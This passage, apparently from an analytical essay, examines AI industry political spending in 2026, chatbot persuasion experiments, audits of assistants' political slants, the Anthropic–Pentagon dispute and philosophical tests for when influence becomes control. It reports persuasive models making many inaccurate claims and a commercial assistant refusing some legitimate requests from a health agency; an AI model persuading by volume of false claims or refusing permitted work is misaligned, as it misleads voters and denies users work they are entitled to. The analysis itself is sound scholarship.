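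Many observers think the money backfired. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In a poll of likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew that an AI super PAC was helping. The poll should be read with some caution because a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, paid for it. Most of the advertisements also did not discuss AI, so voters may not have known where the money came from. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance.

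It also matters for Walzer's theory that the advertisements didn't mention AI. He thought that power should go to those who persuade their fellow citizens. A donor who wants weaker AI rules but pays for an advertisement about something else is not trying to persuade anyone about AI rules. That makes it easier to call the spending buying a result than if the advertisement had argued for federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones.

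### Influence that vote counts miss

The threat of political spending can influence politicians even if no money is spent. If a state legislator dropped a planned AI safety bill after remembering the $8 million spent against Bores, the election filings would not show it. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the super PACs were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future still had $34 million shortly before the general election, and a politician might reasonably worry about how it would be spent.

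The cryptocurrency industry had shown that this could work, or at least appear to. Fairshake took credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. But Brown won a seat again in 2026 although the industry spent $64 million to stop him, and White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. Some politicians were never deterred by such spending. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, campaigned against AI super PACs and won election to the state senate.

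Spending on safe seats makes more sense if the aim is access, because the winner may remember the support even though it cannot change the result. Sledge suggests that the networks may have wanted "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. AI companies and executives also gave directly to party leaders who were certain to be re-elected. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists about $109,000 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,000 for Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. These are small sums for an AI company, and the experiment with congressional offices described earlier suggests donations help people get meetings.

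It is harder to show that access changed a law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the law closer to California's. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and by then Leading the Future had named Bores as a target. Hochul may have given in to this pressure or simply wanted the two states to have similar rules. Lobbying totals do not help much with such questions, because federal disclosures do not divide a company's quarterly spending by issue and so do not show how much Google or Meta spends on AI policy.

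The industry got most of what it wanted from the executive branch. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, judged that much of the AI plan the White House published in 2025 echoed the industry's lobbyists. That December, Donald Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. The Greek Courier (2026) reported that he gave the same reason as the industry, competition with a "unified" China. The White House also pressed Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill. In March 2026 it proposed a framework under which federal law would override state AI laws, and Leading the Future's nonprofit urged Congress to adopt the framework, according to Common Dreams.

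The network's own money probably cannot explain how the policy began. Fortune (2025) reported that when Leading the Future launched, it planned to align itself with the position of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. The White House therefore already held something like the view the network was promoting. Earlier donations and lobbying may have helped form that view, and later money may have kept it in place. Common Dreams counts Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz among the top donors to Trump's movement. But donors may also have given to politicians who already agreed with them, which is the usual difficulty with evidence of this kind.

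Congress was less helpful. In 2025 the Senate removed a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and Leading the Future launched the following month. In November 2026, after spending most of its money, the network was still asking for a national rulebook. AI money had not bought a federal statute that met this central demand, although the administration shared the demand and had done a good deal to meet it without one.

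The incentive to keep trying is likely to last. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a paper from May 2026, argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and so increased the industry's interest in regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the companies they regulate. This argument is about motives, so it doesn't show how often companies succeed.

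### Do rival fortunes cancel out?

If one group of AI donors supports regulation and another opposes it, perhaps neither gets its way and ordinary voters decide. The Bores race looks a little like this. Two networks spent about $23 million, and neither had supported the winner.

One race is weak evidence, though, because opposing fortunes can offset each other only where both sides spend. By late June, New York's was the only contest in which the two sides had fought over the same seat, according to Kovacevich. Leading the Future spent in 50 races, and in most it had no rival of similar size. The networks also disagree about only some questions, and a citizen who wants to stop data centre construction altogether has no obvious ally in either.

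Even a perfect balance would not give other citizens more influence. In the earlier example of ten citizens, one spent 420 and the other nine spent 20 each, which left each of the nine with about 3 percent of the influence. If one of the nine becomes rich and also spends 420, total spending rises from 600 to 1,000. The first spender's share of the influence falls, but so does the share of each of the remaining eight, to 2 percent.

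The example treats influence as a share of attention and ignores what people want. On a single law, the two rich citizens may want opposite outcomes, so their efforts may cancel out and leave the decision to the other eight. But both still have far more influence than the rest over which laws come up for a vote and which candidates can afford to run.

The disagreement between Andreessen and Amodei would therefore not satisfy Rawls. A bus driver with strong views on AI can vote, write to her representative and knock on doors, as they can, but she cannot give a super PAC $1 million. Walzer would object to both donors, whichever had the better policy, because they used money where only persuasion should count.

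The best argument for rival fortunes is that one of them may be spent on what the public wants. In a March poll that Rogelberg cites, 57 percent of voters thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and Public First gave money to candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Those voters may get better laws, but this would only be what Enns called coincidental representation. Similarly, Lasher's voters could choose a candidate who owed nothing to either AI network, but he had $10 million from Bloomberg behind him.

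## Can AI capability bring political control without buying it?

The AI donors of 2026 had to pay for advertisements and hope that voters would watch them. Campaign finance rules apply to cases like this, where one person pays another. An AI company that changes how its chatbot answers questions about abortion pays nobody and has nothing to report, although the change may reach millions of voters. Political control also requires no payment when a ministry cannot work without a supplier's AI system, or when a government needs so little work from its citizens that it can ignore a strike.

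### How far chatbots change people's minds

Political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Conversations with chatbots have had larger effects in experiments, but on people's stated attitudes rather than their votes.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

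Hause Lin and colleagues used a similar design in a *Nature* study that Vargiu and Nai describe. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people.

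| Subject of the conversation | Average effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 707 policy issues (2025) | 9.4 points | After one month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained for one model, GPT-4o |
| Harris or Trump (2025) | 2 to 3 points | After one month, about a third remained |
| Ten UK policy issues (2026) | 12.9 points | After 5 to 10 months, 1.9 points remained |

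The effect on support for candidates was smaller, probably because most Americans already had firm opinions of Harris and Trump. When Lin and colleagues tested a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effect reached ten points or more. But a rise on these scales doesn't always change a vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for Trump.

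In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as attitudes by inviting participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect came mainly from people who already supported the cause, and the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. A campaign might therefore benefit more from using AI to get its supporters to act than from using it to win over opponents.

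The AI models owe much of their success to speed. The human persuaders in the 2026 comparison included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The models still beat them by 4.6 points. A debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced about 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' speed and message length, the advantage disappeared, at least against debaters who had since received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, whether a person or a model made them.

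Many of those claims are wrong. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a recent version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive and its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a system with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. Listeners can't be relied on to catch these errors. In the 2026 study, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

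All these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a voter at home can leave the conversation at any time. Even among people who stay, most of the effect fades within a year. A campaign that first has to persuade strangers to have a ten-minute conversation will probably change few minds this way.

### Who decides what the assistant says

People already bring their questions to a popular assistant, so the company that runs it, unlike a campaign with a persuasive chatbot, does not have to coax anyone into using it.

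Campaigns on every side can get persuasive chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model small enough to run on a laptop and added a system that picked the most promising of several draft replies. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching GPT-4o. One company would therefore find it hard to monopolise AI persuasion. Both a landlord and a tenants' association could use it, though the landlord may still be able to pay for more conversations.

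An invented example shows why the provider matters more. If a campaign persuades one voter in a hundred to talk to its chatbot and moves each of them by 10 points, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. If half of all voters use the same assistant and a slant in its answers moves each of them by only 1 point, average opinion moves by 0.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) make the related point that even if rival campaigns had equal access to the best models, the suppliers could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

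The persuasion experiments do not show how large a provider's effect would be, because their models were instructed to persuade. But there is good evidence that providers' assistants differ in how they treat politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. The scripted user revealed a randomly chosen political identity in small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

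On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users of every political identity, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any of them. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, accommodated only conservatives. Every assistant would agree with the user about pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that silence on abortion is a policy rather than an inability to take sides. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six assistants held the same position whoever was asking.

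These policies can change without notice. An older version of Grok accommodated liberal users on abortion too, but a newer one didn't. xAI may not have chosen this change, since such behaviour can also emerge from training, and outsiders usually can't tell which happened. Still, the company, unlike its users, can decide whether to correct the behaviour.

Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected ratings of AI answers from 7,434 people and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal, while Grok's do not. Users who dislike one assistant's slant can switch to another. They may also discount what they hear from an assistant they think is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people were told about its alleged political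 bias.

Both checks work only if people notice the bias. A newspaper's critics and admirers can read the same front page, but each user of an assistant sees only her own conversation. An assistant that agrees with everyone doesn't push public opinion in any particular direction, but it still leaves citizens without a common text to argue about.

The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a reason to treat control of such systems as power even when the owner favours no party. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that social media platforms govern public communication, meaning that they make, implement and enforce its norms. They do this partly by shaping communication through decisions about who may post, whether anonymously, in what format and under what rules. They also distribute attention by filtering an enormous number of posts down to a short list and ranking it.

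Lazar allows that users, rather than platforms, may be largely to blame for abuse and falsehood online, but he replies that governments too must protect people from harms that other people cause. He also finds the usual theories of free expression too narrow for the problem, because a speaker can be left without an audience even if nobody silences her.

Lazar's account was written about social media, but it applies even more strongly to AI assistants, because an assistant writes the answer itself instead of choosing among things other people have written, and the user may never see what it left out. Governing communication still doesn't amount to governing a country. How much political control it brings depends on how much directing people's attention and answering their questions changes what voters and officials do, and Lazar deliberately leaves that kind of empirical question aside.

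### Authority through expertise

Technology companies can also gain influence inside the institutions that use their products. *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) adapts Walzer's theory to explain this, adding a "sphere of the digital" to his list. The main good in this sphere is digital products and expertise, and companies earn their position by merit, so the company that writes the best software deserves to lead. That lead becomes unjust when it brings authority over medicine, teaching or public administration, because skill in software doesn't justify authority in those fields.

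Little in the examples Stevens and colleagues give would violate a bribery or privacy law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built a system for phones to record close contacts. It protected users' privacy well and also gave the companies a role in public health. In education, Google gives certificates to "Reference Schools" that make outstanding use of its tools and trains teachers to use them. Stevens and colleagues think that companies like these now have a say in what pupils learn and how, although they lack a teacher's expertise and aren't accountable as a public body is.

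Schools and hospitals often ask for this help because they are short of staff and policymakers tell them that digital tools are the answer. Stevens and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine the institutions that invite the companies in as closely as the companies.

Critics may doubt that a digital sphere exists, since software now runs through every part of life. Stevens and colleagues concede the difficulty but defend the idea as a useful device. A more practical problem is that Walzer's rule forbids only advantages that have nothing to do with the good in question. A hospital that chooses a company's diagnostic system because it finds more tumours has an excellent medical reason. The company oversteps when it starts to settle matters that call for a doctor's judgement, such as which patients to treat first. The same contract can easily cover both diagnosis and these decisions,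 especially when the software makes them routinely.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Dependence gives a supplier leverage over a government only if the government cannot easily replace or compel the supplier. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tested both conditions.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, it was the first frontier AI model approved for classified government networks. The account of what followed comes mainly from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing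 these limits and could not see how the Department of War used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept and said that otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

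Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Mayer Brown notes that the government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but said the department was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It ruled two to one on a designation made under a separate legal power (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, and Morse wrote in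 November that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither Anthropic nor the military managed to make the other accept its terms. But the government had far more power to punish. It could take away the company's federal customers and threaten its business with contractors, while Anthropic could only decline to sign. The company's leverage was weak because, as Hegseth said, he had many other vendors to choose from.

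The government seems to have needed Claude to some extent. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" and considered compelling Anthropic to supply it. The department kept negotiating after the ban, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. If no rival could have done the work, a refusal to sell would have come much closer to a veto over military policy. Even someone who admires Anthropic's two conditions could object to any company having that power.

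A less visible kind of control appeared in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice or negligence. But for a time, safeguards that a private company had built for the general public limited what a health agency could do with the model, and unlike a contract clause, they took effect without anyone having to enforce them.

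Walzer would care as much about the government's conduct as about the company's. He objected to officials who use political power outside its proper limits, and if the California court is right, officials used the government's buying power to punish a critic. Control of AI may therefore strengthen those who already hold office as well as those who build the systems.

### When nobody needs the citizens' work

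The two uses that Anthropic refused have something in common. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance of a whole population used to take many analysts, any of whom might leak. A government that can do both with machines depends less on the consent of the people who work for it. Some writers on AI have generalised this into an argument about citizens as a whole, among them Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It goes roughly as follows:

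1. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers. Most of this comes from ordinary people's labour.
2. People can withhold their labour by striking, resigning or disobeying. Those in charge therefore have a reason to keep them fairly content, in addition to whatever the constitution requires.
3. As AI systems do more of the work, withholding labour does less damage.
4. Those in charge then have less reason to make concessions, and people's votes and rights lose some of the support that protected them.
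5. Citizens with less political influence find it harder to pass laws that would restore their position.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a similar circle but start from inequality. If the gains from AI go to a few while human labour loses value, they expect more elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. A weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality, so inequality grows further. They think a sudden shock, such as AI displacing many workers, could speed this up and leave society in a lasting state where ordinary citizens have little say. Part of their circle depends on buying influence, which the five-step argument does not require.

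Workers' loss of leverage depends on AI replacing them. AI could instead make them more productive, which would give them more leverage. Bell and Korinek want governments to encourage this kind of AI through research funding, and to stop taxing employment more heavily than automation. Whether such policies can work depends on how capable the systems become, since a tool that helps an accountant today may later do her whole job.

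The argument also assumes that labour has been an important source of political influence. Pensioners are a difficult case for this assumption, since most of them do no paid work but governments are careful not to offend them. They vote at high rates, and perhaps that is enough to give them influence. A defender of the argument could answer that society still depends on workers, who have reason to protect pensioners because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has yet seen whether voting still gives people influence when hardly any of their work is needed.

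Oil states are the closest test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' earnings. Several are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests sound institutions can survive the change. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Norway has always needed human teachers, nurses and police officers.

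Evidence about inequality and democracy counts more directly against Bell and Korinek. In its main analyses, *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy* (Ansell and Samuels, 2018) found no statistically significant effect of inequality on countries' democracy ratings five years later. These data cannot settle the question for AI, because every country in the sample still depended on human labour. If that dependence kept unequal democracies stable, their record would be a poor guide to what would happen if AI removed it.

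Bell and Korinek say that other ways of distributing income may become necessary if AI undermines the labour market. One option is to pay everyone an income from the profits of AI. This would prevent poverty but not restore the leverage that people lose. Workers who quarrel with the government can strike, whereas people who live on a government payment have to worry that it might stop. The income could therefore make citizens more dependent on the state, unless they held it as a right that officials could not easily withdraw.

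The argument is therefore plausible but largely untested. It is most convincing for armies, police and surveillance, where replacing a few hundred thousand people would be enough to remove an old check on rulers. It is less convincing for the economy as a whole, where AI would have to replace most workers before a general strike became harmless.

### What dominance and fair value cover

Walzer's idea of dominance fits institutional dependence best. If a company's expertise gives it authority over schools or ministries, that expertise is a dominant good in his sense. The idea also covers an owner who gains influence over public debate through the technical success of a popular assistant.

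Persuasive chatbots are a harder case for Walzer, because a campaign that uses one does win by persuading people. But in the experiments, the chatbot seems to succeed largely by making more claims faster, many of them false. Walzer would have to say that persuading people means more than changing their minds, and he would then need a test for telling the two apart.

Walzer's concept of dominance explains little about the loss of counterweights, because no one converts economic power into political power when workers lose the power to strike. Workers who strike against a bill are the ones converting economic power, because they use their place in the economy to gain political influence. Read strictly, Walzer's rule would forbid their strike as well as a factory owner's threat to close the plant. He could reply that power at work is already political. Even so, his reasons are for keeping economic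 power out of politics, while the counterweights argument is for making sure both sides have some.

Rawls's guarantee covers both the provider and the indispensable supplier, because it compares citizens' chances of influence regardless of how anyone came to have more. An executive who can change what half the electorate hears from its AI assistant has far more influence than an equally gifted and motivated bus driver, even if she never gives a dollar to a campaign. The phrase "whatever their class" fits her awkwardly, since a salaried engineer with the right access might have the same power. But the guarantee exists because political influence is a positional good, and that reason applies to both.

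Rawls's fair value of the political liberties also covers the loss of counterweights if a few owners gain the influence that everyone else loses. Suppose instead that the state owns the AI systems and recruits its officials fairly from every class. The bus driver and the garage owner then have the same small chance of office, and neither can pressure the government, because it doesn't need their work or their taxes. Rawls would have other objections to such a state if it restricted basic liberties. But fair value compares citizens with one another, and by that comparison the two are equal.

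## When does influence become control?

Neither Rawls nor Walzer fixed the point at which political influence becomes control, but their theories suggest ways of looking for it.

### Impact and influence

In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of political power. A citizen's *impact* is the difference she can make on her own, by voting one way instead of another. Her *influence* also includes the difference she can make by getting other people to believe, vote or choose as she does. The garage owner and the bus driver have equal impact if each has one vote, but the garage owner has far more influence if her leaflets win over 400 neighbours.

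Democracy requires more than equal impact, since two citizens can have equal impact even if one owns a newspaper and the other can't afford a copy. Voters and officials can't have equal impact, because no voter can match a senator's vote on a bill. They could in principle have equal influence. If senators always voted as most of their constituents wished, and voters could quickly remove any who didn't, a senator's own opinion would count for no more than anyone else's.

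Dworkin did not want such a system, because he thought officials should sometimes lead public opinion and doubted that private citizens should have equal influence. He separated two objections to the political influence of someone as rich as a Rockefeller. One is that nobody should have so much more influence than others, whatever its source. The other is that nobody should be so rich, and that political influence makes this injustice worse by helping the rich keep and increase their unfair advantages. To compare them, he imagined a society where wealth is fairly equal but some people have more influence because they spend more of their money on campaigns, have studied harder or have lived admirably. He saw nothing wrong with their influence, so he rejected the first objection.

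He added that citizens who care about justice should try to persuade as many people as they can. If they held back for fear of becoming too influential, campaigning would be a "pointless minuet of deference".

These are good arguments against equal influence, but they hardly affect Rawls. As *Political Equality, Epistocracy, and Expensive Tastes* points out, Rawls compared only citizens with the same aptitude and motivation. The people in Dworkin's imagined society who study or campaign harder are more skilled or more motivated than their neighbours, so Rawls could accept most of their extra influence. The real disagreement between Rawls and Dworkin is about just fortunes. If the garage owner is entitled to all her wealth, Dworkin's remaining objection does not apply to her, but Rawls would still object that her wealth gives her a better chance of influence.

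Dworkin moved some way towards Rawls in 1996, after a surge of money into American campaigns. He argued that every citizen is entitled to compete for public attention on fair terms, and that almost no one without great wealth, or access to it, had that chance.

### Equal opportunity for influence

Like many philosophers, Joshua Cohen (2004) holds in *Money, Politics, and Political Equality* that citizens should have equal *opportunities* for influence, even if they end up with different amounts of it. This avoids Dworkin's objection that equal influence would require people to stop arguing once they were persuading too many others, because equal opportunity restricts only the advantages people start with.

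In *The Pecking Order* (2023), a book about social hierarchy, Niko Kolodny gives a reason for wanting equal opportunities to influence political decisions. As Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination*, Kolodny thinks people have a claim not to be placed beneath others. The state has enormous power that is hard to escape, and other people make its decisions. If all citizens have the same opportunity to influence those decisions, a citizen who loses cannot point to anyone whose greater influence makes her an inferior. This also answers Dworkin's complaint that people who want equal influence treat politics as a private resource, because a bus driver may care only about justice and still object to living under rules that the garage owner had a better chance to shape.

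Kolodny accepts that equal opportunity may be too demanding outside the polling station, where it could conflict with free expression. His standard for voting procedures is easy to meet. Two voters have equal influence if each has the same chance of casting the deciding vote, assuming every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He admits that this assumption is unrealistic and that a system with rigged district boundaries could meet the standard.

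Makarenko (2012), in *Rawls and the Practice of Political Equality*, argues that Rawls was mainly concerned with control. On this reading, fair value is meant to stop privileged citizens from excluding others and taking over the political process, but it does not require equal influence. Rawls's comparison of politics to a facility with limited space supports this reading. But his definition of fair value also requires roughly equal chances, so a society where chances are unequal can fail his guarantee even if no one has control.

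Pettit's account of agency suggests that control also involves being able to bring about a result reliably in varying circumstances, though not necessarily every time. A donor who helps to pass one bill in a favourable year has influence, but she would be much closer to control if she could get similar bills passed under a different governor and with a hostile press.

### Four tests

Rawls's theory implies a *class test* of whether class predicts political influence among people with equal talent and motivation. The test needs evidence about many people. A researcher might follow several thousand equally able and politically motivated citizens, and record how often those from rich and poor families win office, meet ministers or get a proposal onto an agenda. Studies that compare policy with the opinions of income groups don't apply this test, because they measure what people want but not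 how hard or how skilfully they press for it.

Even with good data, the class test shows only a pattern across society, so it cannot show that a particular donor or company has control. It would also miss an engineer who secretly changed an AI assistant's political answers, if engineers came from every class.

Walzer's rule implies a *meaning test*, which is whether someone gained power because she held a good, such as money, that is no reason for having power. Applying it requires evidence of why officials or voters gave way. One method is to keep the request the same and change what officials know about the person making it, as in the experiment on access in which researchers told some congressional offices that their visitors were donors. New Rambler Review's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform* similarly criticises a proposal to give voters roughly equal political power,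 on the grounds that it neglects differences in where unequal power comes from.

The meaning test ignores scale. A motorist who pays an official $50 to cancel a parking fine fails it as clearly as a company that buys control of a ministry. The test also overlooks control gained for good reasons, as when a party wins elections honestly for forty years until no opposition can challenge it.

The *opposition test* is whether someone gets her way against the settled opposition of a majority. "Settled" excludes opinions that people drop once they hear the arguments. The evidence would include repeated polls, a decision that went against them, and good reason to think this person caused that decision. Causation is hard to show because majorities often lose even when nobody is in control.

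Pettit's "tough-luck test" helps with this problem. Suppose a government builds a prison near someone's home despite her objections. If a fair system working properly would have produced the same decision without any ill will towards her, she has had bad luck and is not being dominated. Similarly, a majority's defeat is evidence of a company's control only if the majority would have won without the company's pressure.

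The opposition test gives false alarms on questions that majorities should not decide. Dworkin thought that public preferences should determine whether a town builds a baseball stadium or an ice rink, but not which moral rights individuals have. A civil liberties group that wins a court case for an unpopular sect defeats the majority without controlling the country. The test also misses many cases of control. Most people have no opinion about narrow tax provisions, so there may be no majority to defeat, and someone who can change the majority's mind does not need to defeat it.

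The *anticipation test* is whether people adapt in advance to what someone wants. A minister might drop a clause because she expects a company to object, before the company has read the bill. Early drafts and internal messages could reveal this, as could comparisons with places where the company does no business. But legislators in a healthy democracy also drop proposals they expect voters to dislike. The test is therefore useful only if we know whether the minister fears a good argument, a lost election or a punishment that only this company can inflict.

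She may also be wrong about the company's power, but her mistake may still give the company influence. Pettit quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power".

### Four cases

In the table, "yes" means that the test gives grounds for concern.

| Case | Class test | Meaning test | Opposition test | Anticipation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A donor funds attacks on a legislator who wrote an AI law | Yes | Yes, if the advertisements avoid the subject of AI | No, if the law survives | Yes, if other legislators drop similar bills |
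| A developer tunes a widely used assistant's political answers | Yes for a rich owner, doubtful for an employee | Yes | Unclear, because the majority's opinion may change | Usually no, because users don't notice |
| A supplier threatens to withdraw a system that a ministry relies on | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the ministry gives up a policy most people want | Yes, if officials avoid provoking the supplier |
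| A company persuades legislators with published evidence | Yes, if others cannot afford such research | No | Usually no | No |

Rawls and Walzer would both object to the donor even if he achieved nothing, but whether he has any control depends on what other politicians do next. If they keep proposing AI laws, his money has at most influenced one race.

Rawls and Walzer disagree about a company that uses evidence to influence legislators. Suppose it pays $2 million for a study of accidents involving AI. Rawls would object because an equally gifted and motivated bus driver can't pay for a rival study, so the company's owners have a better chance of influence than she has. Walzer would not object, because the legislators are responding to the evidence and not to the money.

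Walzer's answer is better if the question is about control. Ingham, in *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, objects to unequal power when it lets some people arbitrarily influence decisions according to their own idiosyncratic preferences. An honest study does not give the company that power, because it would have helped the company's opponents if accidents had been common. But suppose the company commissions five studies and publishes only one that suits it. If each study has a one in five probability of favouring the company by chance, the probability that at least one will is about two in three. The company can then usually get the conclusion it wants, whatever the truth is. Rawls's concern remains even when the research is honest, though it is a better argument for publicly funded research than for ignoring the company's study.

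The supplier comes closest to control, because its refusal could stop a policy that almost everyone wants. It can have this power even if it takes nothing from the ministry and only declines to provide a service, as a thought experiment in *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) shows. A patient has a fatal illness, and a doctor who has made the only cure will provide it if the patient becomes his servant. The doctor plainly has power over the patient, even though refusing would leave the patient no worse off than if there were no cure. A company that runs the only system able to pay a country's pensions has similar power over its government.

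Doctors have power over their patients, but *Wealth, Power, and Equality* explains that this is usually acceptable because patients agree to it, can withdraw their agreement and have decent alternatives. A ministry may have had alternatives when it chose its supplier, but five years later its records and staff training may fit only that supplier's system. In that case, the ministry's original agreement does little to justify the supplier's power. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, so Anthropic did not have this kind of power over it.

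It also matters what the supplier wants. A company that won't let a ministry use its system for mass surveillance is deciding what its own product does. If the company threatens to stop pension payments unless the government abandons a tax on AI, it is using the ministry's dependence to decide tax policy. Walzer's rule counts much more clearly against the tax threat, though a supplier that nobody could replace would have worrying power in both cases.

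The developer who tunes an assistant is the hardest case because it might succeed without anyone noticing or adapting. Pettit counts removing, replacing or misrepresenting someone's options as interference. By this standard, a developer whose assistant lies about a candidate interferes with each user's choice, even if few votes change. Answers that are true but selective are harder to classify, since every answer leaves something out.

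### A threshold or a matter of degree?

Imagine a nine-member council that decides by majority vote. Some members always vote as the owner of a local quarry wishes. The table shows his chance of winning a vote, depending on how the other members behave.

| Loyal members | The others vote at random | The others all oppose him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 77% | 0% |
| 4 | 97% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

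The middle column uses Kolodny's assumption that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Under that assumption, the quarry owner's power grows steadily as he gains loyal members, and the fifth adds only three percentage points. If the others unite against him, his power depends entirely on having the fifth member. Control therefore seems to grow by degrees when other people are divided or indifferent, but to begin at a threshold when they unite.

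This helps explain why lobbyists probably have the most influence over provisions that nobody else is watching. With four loyal members, the quarry owner wins nearly every vote on minor matters, but he can lose every vote his neighbours really care about. The same point suggests a working definition of control. A person or company controls a decision if it can get its way even when most of the other people concerned unite against it, and they cannot readily remove or replace it. Any lesser power over the decision is influence, which may still be unfairly large.

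Control in this sense still comes in degrees. It may cover one permit or a whole budget, and last a week or decades. Kolodny considers unequal power less objectionable when it is brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape. We can use the same factors to judge how serious a case of control is.

The threshold between influence and control is easiest to locate for votes, because a majority wins. For law, it depends on whether a company wants to pass a bill or block one, because control of a single committee can be enough to block a bill. A company can therefore gain the power to block laws long before it could write its own.

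Public opinion has no similar threshold. *On Democratic Equality* distinguishes dominant groups' direct use of resources in politics from their power to shape other people's views and preferences. Control over people's views is rarely complete, but a small effect can decide an election. Suppose a candidate is about to lose by 49.8 to 50.2 percent, and a slanted AI assistant moves one voter in 200 to her side. She then wins by 50.3 to 49.7. The assistant's developer has changed the result, although almost all users voted as they would have anyway.

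That developer still lacks control in the sense defined here, because it could not have overcome a ten-point lead. But if it could swing every close election, politicians who expected close races would have a strong reason to please it, so even a modest influence over opinion could give it much more influence over law.

### Does unused power count?

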